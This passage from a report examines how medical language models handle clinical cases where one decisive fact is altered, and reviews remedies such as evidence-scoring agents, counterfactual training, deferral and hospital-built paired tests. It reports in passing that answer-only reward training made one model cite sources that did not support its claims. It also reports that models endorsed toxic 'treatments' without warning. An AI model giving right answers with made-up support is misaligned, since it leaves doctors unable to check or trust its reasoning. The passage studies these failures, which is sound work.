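| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

Random guessing would give 20 per cent, so four of the five models did much better than chance on questions whose essential evidence was missing. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent because it often refused to answer, and each refusal counted as a failure. But a doctor should want a model to refuse when it has not received the scan.

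The instructions may have discouraged other models from refusing, because they required every model to reply with only its chosen option. Doing better than chance is also weak evidence against the models on its own, because a doctor forced to guess would do the same by choosing common diseases. The study had no human group for comparison.

In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make the right answer easier to find. GPT-5's score rose from 66 to 91 per cent with the image, but without it fell from 38 to 20 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. Its earlier correct guesses without the image therefore seem to have depended on the original options. The model may have remembered those options from training, or the wrong ones may have given hints about the right one.

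The replaced images are closer to the paired cases in this report, since a decisive fact changes while the text stays the same. GPT-5 was right on 83 per cent of the originals and 52 per cent of the altered versions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to read. They also don't report how often a model repeated its original answer, so we can't calculate a trap rate or tell how much of the fall came from sticking to that answer.

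All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gu and colleagues found that newer models generally did modestly better, even under the stricter conditions. Current systems may do better still.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Blood thinners do make brain bleeds more likely, so a model that gives the default answer and orders the scan for the drowsy patient with no brain has learned a sound medical link but missed an exception to it. This differs from a shortcut in the strict sense, such as linking Covid-19 to the style of a letter on an X-ray, which has nothing to do with the disease. An image reader could ignore the lettering without losing any medical information, but a language model that ignored blood thinners would give worse advice to most of the patients who take them.

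The two kinds of system also contain different information. A classifier trained only on X-rays and disease labels has no information about what a chest drain is for. It produces a score for each disease, so nobody can ask it to explain the drain or tell it to disregard one. To correct the error, someone has to suspect the drain, label the images and change the model or its training data. A language model's training text probably included the fact that a drain treats a collapsed lung, just as it included the fact that anencephaly means having no brain. A tester can confirm that the model has this information with a single question, and a doctor who notices the mistake can point out the fact and ask again.

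The drug-rule test showed that a model can have knowledge without using it. The models in the Microsoft study could presumably have explained that nobody can read an X-ray without seeing it, but most of them chose a diagnosis anyway.

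## What reduces the error, and what each remedy costs

If a model already has the fact it needs, teaching it more medicine may not help. Some remedies change how the model works through a case, or how developers train it. The model will still sometimes give the familiar answer by mistake, so other remedies are meant to catch the error before anyone acts on it.

### Listing the findings and testing each diagnosis

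The simplest remedy is to instruct a model to list every finding before it names a disease. This should help when the model overlooks the decisive fact. But GPT-5 mentioned that fact in about two-thirds of its errors on MedEinst, so a list alone would probably leave most of them uncorrected. The model also needs to work out what each possible diagnosis predicts and compare that with the patient's findings.

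Chen and colleagues built a system that does both, called ECR-Agent. It runs on the open model Qwen3-32B and handles a case in five steps:

1. The model names five possible diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the case without reference to them and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. For each diagnosis, the system loads a stored chart that links the disease to its usual findings, and keeps the parts that fit this patient.
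3. It searches medical papers and a biomedical database for more evidence, especially findings that distinguish the competing diseases. The model labels each one as matching the case or conflicting with it.
4. The model works backwards from each diagnosis to the findings that the disease should produce. If one is missing from the summary, the model rereads the case to look for it.
5. The system scores each diagnosis, and the model makes a final choice using the scores, its first impressions and similar cases it has solved before.

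The score subtracts conflicting and missing evidence from matching evidence, with a weight (w) for each kind:

score = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

The published record for the young man with chest pain and a previous clot lists four matches for a pulmonary embolism. It lists two matches, one conflict and one missing finding for a collapsed lung. If every weight were 1, the embolism would score 4 and the collapsed lung would score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

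However, one of the two matches for a collapsed lung is wrong. It lists both a previous collapsed lung and a family history of one, but in the altered case only the man's relatives have had one. Whether the system or the paper made this error, the record contains the fact that the edit removed. A table of evidence can be wrong too, so a doctor would still have to check it against the notes.

The table shows the results as Chen and colleagues added the two parts of the system. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, cover only the pairs in which the system got the control case right.

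| System | Control accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) | Trap rate (%) | Altered case right (%) | Altered case: a third diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25 | 11.86 | 43.46 | 29 | 27 |
| With the structured reasoning | 55.49 | 19.94 | 38.32 | 36 | 26 |
| With stored experience as well | 69.49 | 24.21 | 33.75 | 35 | 31 |

Pair accuracy doubled. The structured reasoning seems to have helped the system diagnose the altered patients. The stored experience lowered the trap rate further, but mostly because the system replaced the old diagnosis with a different wrong one. It raised pair accuracy by helping the system solve more controls, although some of those extra controls may belong to harder pairs.

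The stored experience also gave ECR-Agent an advantage over the plain model. This experience came from 853 training cases that Chen and colleagues built in the same way as the test cases, using different patients from the same simulated collection. When the system got a case wrong, GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds of feedback, and the system kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. It may therefore have learned patterns in the simulated data, such as how often rare diseases occur, as well as better ways to weigh evidence. A test on real patients, or on pairs from another source, would show how much of the gain carries over.

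Even the full system got at least one patient wrong in three-quarters of the pairs. It is also bound to be slower and more expensive than a single reply, because it searches for evidence and rechecks the case for several diagnoses.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to test a diagnosis. The system removes or weakens a group of findings that together support the diagnosis, then assesses the edited case. If the diagnosis stays the same without its main support, the model may be relying on something else. Editing a group makes sense because removing any single finding from a typical case often doesn't change the diagnosis.

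A much easier option is to show the model examples of altered problems before it answers. Yan and colleagues tried this with their school maths problems. Models did better on the altered versions after seeing one solved example, and better still after five, but they still did much worse than on the original problems. In a clinic, such examples might also make a model look for exceptions in ordinary cases, so a hospital would have to test it on both ordinary and exceptional ones.

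### Asking several agents

Doctors often discuss difficult hospital cases in a group, and some AI systems imitate this by having several copies of a model take different roles. Chen and colleagues tested two such systems on MedEinst, again using Qwen3-32B. In MDAgent, the copies debate the case. DyLAN selects the copies it rates as contributing most.

Pair accuracy fell from 11.86 per cent for the model alone to 10.34 per cent with MDAgent and 8.11 per cent with DyLAN. Control accuracy also fell, from 40 per cent to 30 and 32 per cent respectively.

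Chen and colleagues argue that discussion strengthens the shared wrong answer, which is plausible because copies of one model have learned the same stereotypes and will tend to make the same mistakes. But the trap rates fell slightly, to 40.34 and 41.69 per cent, so discussion seems to have made the models worse at diagnosis in general, rather than more likely to give the familiar diagnosis. The extra agents also cost more to run and solved fewer pairs.

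### Training on cases with one fact changed

Developers could also correct the imbalance in the training text by adding many cases in which an unusual fact changes the answer. Writing these cases by hand is slow, so two research teams generated them from clinical guidelines.

*DiagLoop* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) used a large model to invent patients for training a small one, Qwen3-8B. The large model starts with a disease and constructs a patient who has it, which is much easier than diagnosis. Its first drafts passed the researchers' checks 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when it had to diagnose a patient. A separate checker compares each invented case with the guidelines. When the small model makes a mistake, the checker finds the first faulty step, and the next round of training includes more cases of the kind that led to the mistake.

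The researchers tested the resulting model on simulated patients from DDXPlus, the collection on which MedEinst is built, and compared it with a model trained more simply on the same kind of checked cases. Accuracy barely rose, from 78.9 to 79.8 per cent, but the share of answers with fully correct reasoning rose from 64.8 to 70.2 per cent. On new pairs in which a change alters the diagnosis, the full method scored 5.4 points higher. Both models were trained on changed cases, so this figure measures the benefit of choosing the cases more carefully. The total benefit of training on changed cases could be larger.

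The medical version took a modest 342 hours of processor time. The greater expense is probably the expert work of putting guidelines into a form that a program can check. The checker wrongly accepted about 5 per cent of cases, and the trained model did slightly worse than the simpler one in one of the ten disease categories.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned each guideline recommendation into a short program that takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action. They ran each program on an invented patient, changed one fact and ran it again, keeping the case only if the recommendation changed. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on a mixture of ordinary and changed cases.

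Its average score on four outside benchmarks rose by about 5.5 points, from 53 per cent. It corrected 325 of the original model's wrong answers but got 93 questions wrong that the original had got right. Giving the original model relevant guidelines raised its average by less than a point, and training it on the raw guideline text lowered it by almost five. Practice at applying the rules therefore seems more useful than further exposure to their wording.

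None of those four benchmarks uses paired cases, so the results don't show that the model became better at abandoning a familiar answer. The training questions also stated which fact had changed and gave its old and new values. They were easier in that respect than real practice, where the decisive fact isn't marked in a patient's notes.

It is unclear whether such training carries over to new kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method works for new combinations within the guidelines they encoded. Removing any one kind of variation from the training lowered the share of fully correct reasoning by 1.9 to 4.2 points, so practice with one kind probably does not replace practice with another. On 100 real case reports, experts judged the reasoning fully correct in 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after the simpler training. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.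 A more direct test would train a model on changed kidney results and then test it on changed dates or past illnesses.

Training that rewards only the right answer can also make a model's citations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model that searches medical sources and cites them. Rewarding right answers raised its accuracy by five points, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that did not support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. When a right answer earned credit only if the cited evidence supported every claim, that share fell to 4.7 per cent and accuracy stayed at 75 per cent. The experiment did not involve changed patient facts, but a model trained on paired cases could also learn to give the right answer with a made-up reason, leaving the doctor who uses it with little to check.

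### Deferral, drug rules and reading the case first

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still limit the harm from its mistakes. One way is to run each case several times and pass it to a doctor when the answers disagree. Shidara and colleagues found that agreement between runs was informative enough to guide this decision. They recommend the approach but did not test it in practice.

Deferral can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Of the 20 mARC questions that most doctors missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was undecided on only 4. A system that deferred only when undecided would answer the other 16 and get 5 wrong. Referring the 4 undecided questions to doctors might not have helped much either, given how badly the doctors did on this set. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also send doctors more cases that the model had got right. Each additional run costs more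 money.

Ordinary software can apply a written drug safety rule, such as the creatinine clearance threshold for tramadol, without a language model. It compares the patient's value with the threshold, so the result does not depend on how familiar the case is. The program decides whether the rule applies, and the language model can still write the explanation.

The program is limited by its rules and data, however. Someone has to write the exceptions, update the rules and check that the clearance is recent. A stomach ulcer mentioned only in a scanned letter will not trigger a rule. A language model that extracts such facts from the notes can miss the decisive one before the software runs. Many cases in this field, such as a man with chest pain and a previous clot, also have no simple rule to settle them.

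A third safeguard is for the doctor to read the case and write down a provisional opinion before seeing the model's advice. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment often went along with wrong suggestions, and an opinion formed beforehand gives a doctor something to compare the advice with. This won't help if the doctor also mistakes the case for a familiar one, and it takes some of the time the system was supposed to save. A trial could measure the effects on errors and time by randomly assigning doctors to see the advice before or after recording their own opinion.

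### Trusting the text too much

A model that always trusts the case in front of it over what it learned in training will also trust a case that is false. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what happens when the text is false. They took 203 questions about medical treatments, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 altered questions, some with apparently rigorous evidence that heroin or a bowling ball improved patients' health.

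The nine models mostly answered as if the treatments were real. They usually followed the evidence in the trial reports when given them, and were more likely to call the effect uncertain without them. With the reports, up to 80 per cent of their responses about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was wrong. One model reinterpreted a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. This resembles the "overthinking" in MedEinst, except that here the model explained away its own knowledge to fit the text.

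Instructing the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with that instruction, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 points on average for every model. On two small models, Mo and colleagues also tried having a separate model flag implausible evidence and having the model answer from memory before reading the trials. Both remedies made the small models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

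Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look. The questions ask what the supplied studies show, so a model that reports their results is literally correct. Accepting a made-up word is also sensible, since new drugs have unfamiliar names. But a doctor who asked about a toxic substance would expect at least a warning, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where the boundary should lie. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were fairly small or old by current standards.

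These results seem to conflict with those from paired cases, in which models ignore the text and rely on what they have learned. But both errors could come from following a familiar procedure. A question about a set of trials usually calls for a summary of their results, just as a drowsy patient on a blood thinner usually needs a scan. If this conjecture is right, making a model more faithful to the text will not fix both problems. A model needs to check whether the usual procedure makes sense in the case at hand.

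### When to query an unusual detail

An unusual detail in a patient's notes may be decisive, or it may be a typing error. The odds depend on how common the condition is and how often people record it by mistake:

odds that the entry is correct = patients who truly have the condition ÷ patients whose records list it by mistake

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 patients' records list a given condition by mistake. If 2,000 of those 100,000 patients really have had a blood clot, the odds are 200 to 1 that an entry for a clot is correct. If only one of them has a very rare malformation, the odds are 10 to 1 that an entry for it is a mistake. Other evidence in the notes, such as an earlier scan or a drug that only makes sense if the entry is true, can change these odds considerably.

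A system should query a detail when it is doubtful and the treatment depends on it. In the heparin calculation, a 50 kg man needs 1,500 units, but if someone types 500 kg, the same formula gives 15,000. A system that uses the weight as typed will recommend ten times the right dose. One that silently assumes 50 kg may be right, but it hides the error and will sometimes "correct" a figure that was true. The system should ask for confirmation of the weight. A doubtful entry that doesn't affect the treatment can wait, because users will soon ignore a system that queries everything.

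If an emergency leaves no time to ask, the system should state both readings and look for an action that is safe under either, such as a treatment whose dose doesn't depend on the doubtful weight.

### Building paired tests from local cases

A hospital can build its own small test, because published tests can't show how a system will perform with that hospital's patients, notes and instructions. Doctors could start with real cases in which the standard advice would have been wrong, and remove anything that identifies the patients. They would then write a control version of each case by changing the decisive fact back to its usual value. Using real cases means they don't have to invent unusual patients. The five kinds of change that Adewuyi and colleagues used in MamaBench would help them look beyond rare diseases.

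Each pair should also have a third version with a change that doesn't affect the right answer, such as a different job or an old, unrelated injury. Zhang and colleagues also used pairs in which the right diagnosis stays the same. Without such cases, a system could score well by changing its answer whenever it came across something odd.

At least two doctors who did not write the cases should answer every version without seeing the answer key, and be free to ask for more information. If they disagree about the right answer, the pair should be rewritten or dropped. A hospital could also reuse the questions from the physicians' review of MedEinst by Chen and colleagues, one of which covers whether the edit left any artificial pattern. But doctors should still attempt the cases, and their scores would also allow a comparison with human performance.

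The hospital should test the complete system its staff will use, including its instructions, its access to records and any drug software. It should run each version several times, in separate conversations. It should report pair accuracy, the trap rate and how often the system changed its answer when it should not have. Someone should also read the wrong answers, because a missed danger matters more than a poorly worded diagnosis.

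A hundred pairs would be enough to find a serious problem but not to choose between two similar systems. If a system got 80 controls right and repeated the answer in 16 of their altered versions, its trap rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 30. The hospital should keep the cases private, so they don't end up in training data, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.
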